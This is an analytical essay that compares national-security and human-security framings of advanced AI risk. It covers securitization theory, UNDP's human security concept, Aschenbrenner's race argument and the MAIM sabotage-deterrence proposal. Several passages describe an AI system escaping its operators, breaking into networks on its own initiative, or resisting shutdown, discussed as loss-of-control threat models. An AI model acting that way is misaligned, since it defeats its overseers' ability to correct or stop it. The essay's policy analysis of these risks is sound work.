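# Advanced AI risk as human security or national security

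## What a security frame is and where human security came from

National security and human security differ on whom a security policy should protect. National security is the protection of a state's survival, territory, institutions and power, mainly by the state itself. Human security is the protection of individual people from severe threats to their lives, livelihoods and dignity, including threats from their own state. Both ideas predate the current worry about artificial intelligence, but people now apply them to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Each is a frame, or a way of presenting a problem that settles what is at stake, what causes the problem and who should act.

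Suppose an AI system can find unknown flaws in common software and write programs that exploit them. An official who thinks in terms of national security will picture a hostile government using it to shut down the power grid and the army's supply networks in the first hours of a war. The official will want to keep the system from that government and tell outsiders as little as possible about it. The official will also see the system as an asset in friendly hands, and will want the country's own agencies to have first use of it.

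Someone who thinks in terms of human security will picture a hospital that loses its patient records during a night shift, or a journalist whose own government reads the messages on her phone. The attacker might be a foreign army, a criminal gang or the local police. A rural clinic with no computer staff is in more danger than a defense ministry. Repairing the flaws quickly everywhere helps these people, as do legal limits on what the police may do with the system. The two descriptions lead to opposite advice at least on whether an intelligence agency should keep a flaw secret for its own use, because doing so also leaves the flaw open in the hospital.

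The software is the same in both descriptions. The answers to five questions differ:

- Whom does the policy protect?
- From what?
- Who does the protecting?
- By what means?
- Who decides?

Security for whom, from what and by whom are standard questions in the field, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* lists them in nearly those words. A security frame also needs to specify the means of protection and who decides whether a danger is real. Two governments can try to protect the same people from the same danger and still disagree about using force, or about whether a general, a parliament or the people in danger should decide that the danger is real.

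### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998), is centrally concerned with who decides what counts as a security issue. It is known as the "Copenhagen School" because Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s, many scholars wanted to extend the word "security" from armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde kept survival as the core of its meaning and asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival. They used "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the parts of this process, and the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates them.

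1. A *securitizing actor* makes the claim. This is usually a person or group with authority, such as a minister or a government. In the Iraq case it was President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair.
2. The actor points to a *referent object*, the thing that needs protection. It must have, in the words of the 1998 book, "a legitimate claim to survival". Often it is the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an animal species. Bush and Blair spoke for their own countries and their allies.
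3. The actor describes an *existential threat* to that object, so urgent that ordinary procedure would come too late. Here it was Saddam Hussein's supposed stock of weapons of mass destruction.
4. An *audience* accepts the claim or rejects it. Until the audience accepts, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".
5. Acceptance opens the way to *extraordinary measures*, such as mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights or, in this case, war.

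The weapons turned out not to exist, so an audience can accept a threat that isn't real. It is also hard to say what counts as acceptance. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the theory and its applications, observes that Bush persuaded a majority of Americans, and cites work by Roe on Britain, where Blair failed to win over the public but got the consent of Parliament. This leaves it unclear whether the issue was securitized in Britain. The 1998 book does little to settle this, because its only test is whether the claim gains "enough resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate. Some scholars treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. Salter proposes separating popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. That fits AI fairly well, because engineers, ministers and voters hear quite different arguments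 about it.

Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), argued that to say "security" is to do something, as with a bet, a promise or the naming of a ship. By using the word, a representative of the state claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary". A threat can be real whether or not it is securitized. The Copenhagen School worries that an issue that leaves ordinary politics also leaves ordinary debate and legal restraint, so its members tend to favor desecuritization, the return of an issue to normal politics. Their critics answer that some problems, including climate change, are grave enough to justify securitization despite these losses.

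The referent object can also be larger than any state. When it is humanity, for example, scholars call the process macrosecuritization. Existential security means protecting humanity as a whole from collapse or extinction. Human security is different because it starts from individual people.

Wæver doubted that the security of individuals was a usable concept. He argued that national security is an established debate with its own practices, and that the security of anyone else has meaning only by contrast with it. If every harm to a person counts as a security problem, "security" becomes a synonym for whatever is politically good. The word also carries a history of threat and defense, so applying it to a new problem invites the state to take charge. His essay came out a year after the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had proposed a concept of security centered on individuals.

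### The 1994 report

The proposal appeared in UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994*, whose chief architect was the economist Mahbub ul Haq. Haq had already pressed economists to treat people as the purpose of development and not just its instruments, and Gasper's *Human Security* (2020) describes the 1994 report as an attempt to do the same for security. The Cold War had just ended, and many wars were now being fought within countries. The report argued that governments had for too long understood security as the defense of territory, while ordinary people wanted protection from disease, hunger, unemployment, crime and political repression.

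UNDP described human security as both safety from chronic threats, such as hunger and repression, and protection from sudden, hurtful disruptions of daily life. It linked these to two older phrases, "freedom from fear" and "freedom from want". The US secretary of state used both in a 1945 report on the conference that founded the United Nations, warning that no charter could keep the world safe from war if people had no security in their homes and jobs. UNDP divided human security into seven components.

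| Component | What people need | UNDP's evidence in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | An assured basic income, from work or a public safety net | Only about a quarter of the world's people may have had one |
| Food | Physical and economic access to food | Some 800 million people went hungry although the world had enough food |
| Health | Protection from disease, and access to care | Infectious and parasitic diseases killed 17 million people a year in developing countries |
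| Environmental | Usable water, land and air | About 1.3 billion people in developing countries lacked clean water |
| Personal | Safety from physical violence by the state, other states, criminals or family members | Roads in South Africa killed three times as many people in 1993 as political violence did |
| Community | Safe membership of a family, an ethnic group or another community | About half of all states had seen recent ethnic strife |
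| Political | Respect for basic human rights | Amnesty International found repression, torture, ill-treatment or disappearances in 110 countries |

Road deaths show how far UNDP's approach is from the Copenhagen view. Critical Legal Thinking gives them as the textbook case of something that kills many more people than terrorism but never becomes a security issue. UNDP listed them as a threat to personal security. Its list of such threats begins with torture by the state, which is the sharpest break with national security, which treats the state as the protector. When UNDP's field offices asked people around the world what made them feel insecure, a man in Ecuador named violence, delinquency and the police.

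The 1994 text is awkward to apply to the most extreme AI risks because it ranks daily worries above "the dread of a cataclysmic world event". It even states that the prospect of collective suicide by nuclear weapons "was always exaggerated". Its definition could cover a sudden catastrophe, since few things would disrupt daily life more, but it was not written with one in mind.

### Narrow and broad versions

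Governments that took up the idea soon disagreed about its scope. Canada and Norway preferred a narrow version built on freedom from fear, which meant protecting people from violence, above all in armed conflict, and leaving poverty and disease to other policies. This version appealed to them because a foreign ministry could act on it, and Canada used it in the campaign against landmines. Japan held to the broad version, which gave freedom from want equal weight. Supporters of the broad version point out that hunger, disease and natural disasters kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined. But the broad version is less focused, and *What is human security?*, a short briefing on the concept, finds that it has rarely guided research programs, though it may help advocates.

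Japan also launched and helped pay for the independent Commission on Human Security, under Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and the economist Amartya Sen. Its report, *Human Security Now* (2003), replaced the seven components with a single idea, that human security protects "the vital core of all human lives" from severe and widespread threats. The commissioners defined this core as a set of elementary rights and freedoms but refused to list them, because people in different societies regard different things as vital. Without a list, the definition can cover dangers nobody had thought of in 2003, but others have to decide which new dangers qualify.

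The commissioners contrasted human security with state security on four points, which correspond well to the questions above. Human security is concerned with the individual and the community. The threats it covers include pollution, epidemics and long-term oppression as well as foreign troops. International organizations and civil society help provide it alongside the state. Its means include empowering people to protect themselves. The commissioners were understandably ambivalent about the state, which they called the fundamental provider of security but also, at times, a source of threat to its own people.

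Sen also distinguished human development, which concerns growth and its fair distribution, from human security, which concerns "downside risks". South Korea and Thailand had grown for years and shared the gains fairly widely, yet the financial crisis of 1997–99 still ruined people who had no protection against a sudden downturn. By the same reasoning, a forecast that AI will make the average person richer does not show whether people will be protected from sudden losses.

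### What governments agreed to in 2012

Neither UNDP nor the commission could bind any government. In 2010 the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect member states' views, including on a possible definition. The result was the Secretary-General's *Follow-up to General Assembly resolution 64/291 on human security* (2012). On September 10, 2012, the Assembly agreed on a "common understanding" in the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012), usually cited as 66/290. It did so without a vote, according to the official German text of *Resolution 66/290* (2012).

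The member states accepted that all individuals are entitled to freedom from fear and freedom from want. They called for responses that put people at the center, suit the local context and aim at prevention. Then they drew limits:

- Human security does not involve force, the threat of force or coercive measures.
- It is distinct from the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states may step in when a government fails to shield its population from mass atrocities.
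- It does not replace state security.
- It creates no new legal obligations for states.
- It leaves sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction intact, and outside help comes at a government's request.

Several delegations had insisted on such limits. According to United Nations coverage of an Assembly debate, speakers wanted no link to the responsibility to protect and no use of force under any circumstances. In United Nations coverage of a debate on the same theme, Venezuela's representative objected to an attempt to "securitize" economic and social development, which could give powerful states a pretext for intervention. This objection is close to Wæver's.

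By the Copenhagen School's standards, the 2012 version of human security is hardly a securitization, because governments agreed to the word "security" but not to the extraordinary measures that normally go with it. They also kept the primary role for themselves. Under UNDP's categories, the journalist with the tapped phone has a clear claim to protection from her own government. But she has no way to press that claim under Resolution 66/290, because help requires a request from the same government that threatens her. Anyone who proposes human security as a basis for governing AI has to say whether they mean the critical idea of 1994 or the diplomatic text of 2012.

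### Advanced AI and its risks

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. Given a goal, they plan the steps, then write and run software to carry them out, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI of some kind. The methods for making these systems behave as intended, and for noticing when they do not, are still imperfect.

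The risks fall into six broad classes:

- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to commit fraud, break into computers or develop a biological weapon.
- **Accident:** a system fails in a way nobody wanted, such as a medical tool that makes the same mistake in a thousand hospitals.
- **Loss of control:** an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.
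- **Military use:** armed forces rely on AI to select targets, steer weapons or advise commanders, with the danger of wrongful killing and of escalation faster than people can follow.
- **Social and economic harm:** workers lose their livelihoods, or AI systems discriminate against people, manipulate them or feed their delusions.
- **Concentration of power:** a government, a company or a small group gains so much from AI that courts, voters and competitors can no longer hold it in check.

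One system can belong to several classes. The flaw-finding program is a case of misuse when a gang uses it to extort money from a hospital, and of military use when an army uses it to attack a power grid. It is a case of loss of control if it breaks into a network on its own initiative and its operators cannot stop it, and in that case there may be no enemy involved.

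## The case for treating advanced AI as national security

People who treat advanced AI as a national security issue usually begin by arguing that if AI can do the work of scientists, engineers and soldiers, the state with the best AI may be able to impose its will on the others, and every government has to plan for that. Two American texts take this idea furthest. One argues that the United States should win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The other proposes making such a race too risky for any state to try.

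### Aschenbrenner's argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of online essays called *Situational Awareness*. Two of them, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *IV. The Project*, contain the security argument, which has four premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide which states hold power.
2. China can build it, or steal it.
3. Only the state can keep it secure.
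4. A clear lead buys time to make it safe.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the US government has to take charge of the work, together with its allies, and stay well ahead of China.

Superintelligence would be decisive because it would speed up military research. A country with billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

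Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison leaves out the harder case of a nuclear-armed opponent. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear arsenals too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for every missile in the air. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of cutting a nuclear command system off from outside networks, which removes the route for a disabling cyberattack. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. If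 AI greatly speeds up science, the countermeasures may arrive too late. No experiment can settle this, but as Rendall and colleagues observe, even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make governments quicker to launch their own weapons.

Aschenbrenner's case that China can compete is more practical. In 2024 Huawei's best AI chip gave perhaps a half or a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, a disadvantage that a determined government could afford. In the previous ten years China had also built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The American advantage was in algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thought the essential recipe "could be conveyed in a one-hour call". A spy who copied a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, would not even need the recipe. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns that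 a secret project built from existing components might have Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices inside its data centers. Moving the supply chains for those components to the United States would take years.

Aschenbrenner therefore argues that private companies can't protect advanced AI from a determined intelligence service on their own. They would need extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, secure buildings and the help of US intelligence agencies. He also argues that chief executives should not control advanced AI, because democracies do not let them control nuclear weapons and he considers the two comparable.

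His argument differs from ordinary talk of winning mainly in its premise about safety. He argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear of China, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months to check that its systems were under control. He doesn't trust a treaty to provide that time. In his view, Cold War arms control worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating made no difference, whereas a few months of cheating on AI could be decisive. Once the American lead was beyond doubt, he would have Washington offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

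Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't guarantee that a government with a two-year lead would spend any of it on safety. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he trusts startups less. He also presents much of this as a forecast, and expects some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2026, private companies still build the strongest American systems. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that the predictions about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics. Washington has made commercial deals and loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten restrictions.

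### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that superintelligence could be decisive but conclude that no state should try to get it first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think an American crash program in the desert would be easy to see by satellite and to attack, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

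Their reasoning turns on what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Imagine one system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the whole arrangement sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A rival government watching this has two things to fear. The developers may keep control, and then the rival is at their mercy. Or they may lose control, and then everyone is in danger, the rival included. In both cases the rival has a reason to stop the project, and the authors list ways of doing so in order of severity:

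1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack data centers or their power plants openly with cyberweapons.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The developer can't do much to prevent an attack on its project. A data center above ground has no defense against hypersonic missiles, and one below ground takes three to five times as long to build. Training runs also fail unpredictably without any interference, so covert sabotage can look like a bug. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no government will make an open bid for dominance if every government knows its own project is this exposed. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear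 powers.

The nuclear comparison is loose, because nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack and MAIM rests on preemption. A closer parallel is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both would remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities, make the order of escalation clear in advance, and accept inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it ends with the great powers developing superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

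### Chips, weights and national strength

Deterrence only works on governments that have something to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation against terrorists and small hostile states. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group with an expert AI virologist could do far more harm. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biological attacks because a virus copies itself before anyone has a vaccine. They make the same argument about attacks on power and water systems, which often run for years on unpatched software.

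"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a license that identifies each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them, and a chip could report its location and switch itself off if someone moved it across a border. The paper sets a lower standard for protecting model weights than Aschenbrenner does. It calls for companies to keep weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but considers it unrealistic to keep them from a superpower, because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals and expelling them would hand their talent to China. It treats publication as the worst kind of leak, since weights can't be recalled once they are free to download, and would therefore ban the release of models with the skills of an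 expert virologist.

The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness. Nearly all the best AI chips come from Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion would cut off the West's supply. The strategy therefore calls for chip factories at home. It also calls for more drones, easier immigration for AI scientists, and human approval for any seriously escalatory military action. It addresses people losing their livelihoods to AI too, but mainly because mass unemployment would threaten political stability and weaken the state.

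### Where loss of control fits

Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control over AI as a national security problem even when no enemy is involved. They sort loss of control by who causes it, then address each cause with a part of their strategy that they already need for other reasons.

| How people lose control | Response |
|---|---|
| A state starts an intelligence recursion and cannot steer it | Deterrence by threatened sabotage |
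| One person releases a capable AI agent without safeguards | Nonproliferation of chips and weights |
| Firms and armies come to depend on AI until human decisions no longer count | Legal duties of loyalty for AI agents, and better forecasts for the people in charge |

The paper considers loss of control the likely outcome of a full-speed recursion with present safeguards, and warns that officials in a race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

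Their scheme is strongest when the careless party is a foreign government, because a state can threaten it. It is weaker against carelessness at home, where it relies on testing, liability and the prospect that a rival will intervene. They also warn several times that loss of control would endanger "human security", by which they mean existential security rather than UNDP's concept.

### Whether sabotage threats are stable

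Most critics of MAIM accept the danger it is meant to address but doubt that it would work. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways it could fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order an attack. Or they might focus on chips and miss China's development of a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less money and hardware than its American rivals, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Since each side knows that the other might strike on suspicion alone, each has a reason to strike first.

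*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with nuclear weapons into a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth attempting only if the prize exceeds

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. Let D be 100 and I be 1. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, a prize of about 12 justifies it. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize has to exceed 910. A secure arsenal therefore makes waiting the sensible choice. In the AI race as the paper models it, the loser has nothing left to retaliate with, and shares in the disaster if the winner's system goes out of control, so waiting is not safe. This does depend on the assumption that the winner dominates completely. If Fearon is right and nuclear arsenals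 survive, the loser can still retaliate and much of the contrast disappears.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similarly gloomy result with a simpler game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The possibility of preemptive strikes adds to the instability. There are also doubts about whether the threat of sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could hold a project back, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that the red lines are unclear and the attacks hard to trace.

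Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to most of these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would at least reduce the danger. A saboteur does not need a secure arsenal, and the prospect of sabotage deters even if nobody can prove who did it. Red lines can also be vague. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. In most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

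Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or the sabotage goes ahead, so it has little reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that presses on, because the state has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply about tracing the culprit is convincing, but their reply about red lines is less so. The line they care most about is fully autonomous AI research, which developers may reach gradually. AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably the early stage of the process that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a laboratory where people still approve some of the experiments has crossed the line than whether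 a power grid is working, and a government that guesses wrong may bomb the laboratory.

The national security frame also doesn't require threatening data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make itself resilient, whoever gets to advanced AI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war. RAND also argued in July 2026 that a country that loses the initial race but recovers well from AI accidents could pull ahead later. All of them share Aschenbrenner's concern for the security of the United States but give much calmer advice.

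### What only states can do

A more practical argument for the national security frame does not depend on superintelligence. Some of the tools for handling dangerous AI belong only to governments, and mostly to the parts of government that deal with national security.

Intelligence services know how foreign hackers work, and companies mostly do not. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. Governments can also impose export controls, whereas no company could stop its competitors from selling. The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although in January 2026 it began to consider licenses for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case.

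Testing a model for weapons knowledge also requires classified information. A company can't easily check whether its model would help someone build a nuclear bomb, because the people who know aren't allowed to say. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has therefore tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting, and in August 2025 the two announced a filter they had built together to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. The US Defense Department also awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

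Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US have the emergency powers to quickly shut down an AI system that has escaped its operators. If the company refused to shut it down, the realistic option would be to go to court. Officials might not know where the system was running, and even if they cut off grid power, backup generators might keep it going, as they kept data centers running in two recent cases when the grid connection failed.

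These are good reasons to involve the state, and its security agencies in particular, but they don't show that the policy should aim to protect the state. The same spies, tests and export licenses could be used to protect individual people, such as hospital patients.

### China's holistic national security

China has its own national security doctrine, which formally puts people first. Xi Jinping presented "holistic national security", also translated as "overall" or "comprehensive", at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission in April 2014. The National Security Law of 2015 adopted the doctrine. Article 3 makes the security of the people the aim, political security the root and economic security the foundation, with military, cultural and social security as safeguards. Xi's original list of 11 fields included ecology and natural resources but not AI. In May 2023 the commission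 called for better security governance of AI and data.

A list this long looks more like UNDP's seven components than a military doctrine. It differs in its root, political security, which Article 15 of the law ties to the leadership of the Communist Party and the socialist system. This makes the party's rule the condition for protecting the people, so a citizen cannot easily invoke the people's security against the party. The journalist whose government reads her messages would have no better claim under this doctrine than under the UN's 2012 text. China's rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, show how the doctrine affects AI. They forbid discrimination and protect personal data, which advocates of human security would welcome, but they also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power.

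China's version of this view does little to reassure Americans who treat advanced AI as a national security matter. China proposed international cooperation on AI rules in 2025, but NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defense policy, expects such rules to hurt the United States more than China. It argues that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to escape their enforcement. This evidence comes from trade, and an AI agreement that included inspections might go differently.

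### When the state is the danger

Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator could use superintelligence to hold power. Robots could do the policing, AI systems could check every citizen for signs of dissent, and an army of perfectly obedient machines would never join a coup or a popular revolt. Such a dictatorship, unlike past ones, might never end. He is mainly concerned with China, but he also writes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. The obvious objection is that his own proposal would give that power to the US government.

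He replies in *IV. The Project* that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but is stopped by laws, courts and habits that have lasted for centuries, including generals' habit of refusing illegal orders. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, he notes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, so this time he wants Congress to be involved and the Senate to confirm the key officials. Allied governments would provide a further check.

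This comparison between a government and a chief executive is persuasive, but it is less reassuring to citizens, because generals can refuse an illegal order only while soldiers are people. An army of obedient machines would remove that check in the United States just as it would in China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over development, and proposes seven features to reduce the risks. Although the paper takes central control as its starting point, it does not treat central control as safe in itself.

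Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on dividing power. They oppose nationalization, want several states to have advanced AI so that none has a monopoly, and suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or rent out. People whose labor no longer mattered could then still withhold their computing power. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips that need regular authorization and stop working without it. Whoever controls the authorization could switch off the citizens' share too, and they do not explain how to keep a government from doing so.

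## The case for treating advanced AI as human security

A national security strategy gives people little protection from the government that carries it out. Advocates of human security start with that problem, because they don't assume that a secure state means secure people. Most of the material for their argument about AI is in UNDP's *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022), which revised the 1994 concept and gave a chapter to digital technology. The argument has four steps:

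1. States are valuable because they keep people safe, so the security of the state is a means and the safety of people is the end.
2. Many AI harms cross borders, or come from companies or from the victim's own government.
3. A policy that looks first for a foreign enemy will miss many of these harms.
4. Policy should therefore start from the people harmed, and should rank harms by how severe they are, whatever the victims' nationality.

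Few people who treat AI as a national security matter would reject the first step. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win partly because he fears what a dictatorship with superintelligence would do to its people. The disagreement is over how often making a state safer fails to make its people safer. *Human Security and East Asia* (2016) points out that the security of a nation, a state or a regime may conflict with that of individuals. With AI, the conflict is clearest for regimes, since a government can use surveillance to protect itself by endangering its critics. But an invasion or a civil war is a disaster for ordinary people too, so the first step is no reason to neglect the state. UNDP expects national and local governments to take many, if not most, of the practical measures.

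The evidence for the second step is good. In 2020, the median time to notice a cyberattack was 17 days in the Americas and 76 days in the Asia-Pacific region. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 800 secure internet servers per million people, while the world average was above 11,500. These figures predate AI systems that can find software flaws by themselves, but such systems will presumably do the most damage where defenses are weakest. Eritrea had fewer than one secure server per million people, and a strategy for protecting the American power grid would not protect a clinic there.

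The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because governments answer to their own citizens and not to patients in Eritrea. UNDP gives a moral reply, from Amartya Sen, that our choices affect people far away as well as near. It also gives a practical reply, from Oscar Gómez and Des Gasper, that a group can usually be secure only if the groups it is closely connected with are secure too. The practical reply applies to malicious software, since a hijacked server in one country can be used to attack hospitals in another. Only the moral reply applies to harms like those from a biased hiring program, which may affect applicants in only one country.

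### The seven components applied to AI

In 1994, UNDP divided human security into seven components, which sort threats by what a person stands to lose. The table gives one AI harm or risk for each component. The environmental example comes from The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by former heads of government and AI researchers. The examples for food and personal security draw on Corrigan (2024), in *AI For Human Security*, and the rest draw on UNDP's 2022 report.

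| Component | AI harm or risk | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Drivers for taxi apps work 65 hours a week on average, and those who refuse a job risk lower ratings and less work | Good |
| Food | Risk: a hunger forecast overlooks a district with poor data, and relief comes late | Forced |
| Health | Software that detects skin cancer tends to be less precise for Black patients | Good |
| Environmental | Data centers deplete water reserves in regions with drought | Partial |
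| Personal | Armies use AI to pick bombing targets, and it can mistake civilians for fighters | Good |
| Community | Social media algorithms favor angry posts, which can turn groups against each other | Partial |
| Political | At least 64 governments use facial recognition, which can help them find and punish protesters | Good |

The human security frame adds the most when applied to political security. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and with people who aren't white, and police have charged Black people with crimes they did not commit. Better training data could reduce these errors. But a more accurate system would also be better at picking protesters out of a crowd, which would put them at greater risk. An official who asks only whether the system works would miss that risk.

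Economic security also fits well. The algorithm that assigns a driver's jobs can cut her bonus or close her account. Because the platform usually classes her as self-employed, she often has no social protection and no right to bargain collectively. This insecurity is close to what Sen meant by a downside risk. AI's effect on jobs in general is a bigger and less certain question, and UNDP's evidence is about working conditions, not mass unemployment.

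On personal security, Corrigan discusses the Gospel, an AI system that helped select targets in the bombardment of Gaza. Its defenders claim that it reduced civilian casualties. Critics say it helped justify further bombing without confirmed evidence that it was accurate. Whoever is right, the civilians at risk are not citizens of the state that uses the system. Policymakers focused on that state's security have little reason to consider those civilians beyond what the laws of war require.

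The health component covers harms of very different sizes. Developers trained skin cancer software mostly on pictures of light skin, and nearly all data on eye disease come from China, Europe and North America. A medical regulator could address both problems by testing the software on more kinds of patients. An AI system that helps someone create a deadly virus is also a threat to health, but it would need a very different response. A health minister can't tell which to work on first from a list that includes both.

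The evidence on community security is stronger for online engagement than for violence. A post that expresses indignant disagreement gets almost twice as many likes as other posts and more than twice as many shares, but UNDP concedes that researchers have not fully established a link between online hatred and offline violence. Data centers' water use harms people in dry regions, but a steel mill or a golf course using the same water would harm them in the same way, so the harm is not specific to advanced AI.

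Food is the component for which a risk from AI is hardest to identify. UNDP's examples of AI in agriculture are nearly all helpful, such as precise weather forecasts for small farmers in Africa and Asia, and a Uruguayan device that tracks cattle and helps isolate disease outbreaks. The risk in the table is an inference from a tool Corrigan describes, which the World Food Programme uses to predict hunger from data on weather, conflict and prices. AI would more often threaten food security indirectly, when a worker loses her income or an attack shuts down a port.

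Loss of control doesn't have a row because it is a cause, and the components describe losses. An AI system that escaped its operators might damage all seven components at once or none. The components are therefore useful for checking whether a policy leaves anyone out, but they are a poor way to find out what could go wrong inside an AI laboratory.

### Protection from above and empowerment from below

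The 2003 commission on human security recommended combining protection with empowerment. Protection means that states, international agencies, companies and charities shield people from threats. Empowerment means that people gain the means to cope with threats themselves and to take part in decisions about them.

Warehouse work shows why protection and empowerment depend on each other. Some employers use AI to time their workers' breaks and tasks, and to help decide whom to dismiss. A government can limit which data an employer collects and how the employer uses them, but those limits protect workers only if somebody notices a violation. In a survey of members of a shopworkers' union, 67 percent were not at all confident that they understood how their employer used data on their performance, and only 8 percent were moderately or extremely confident. Workers who can see how the software scored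 them can complain about it, but their complaints are useless if no regulator or court has the power to act on them.

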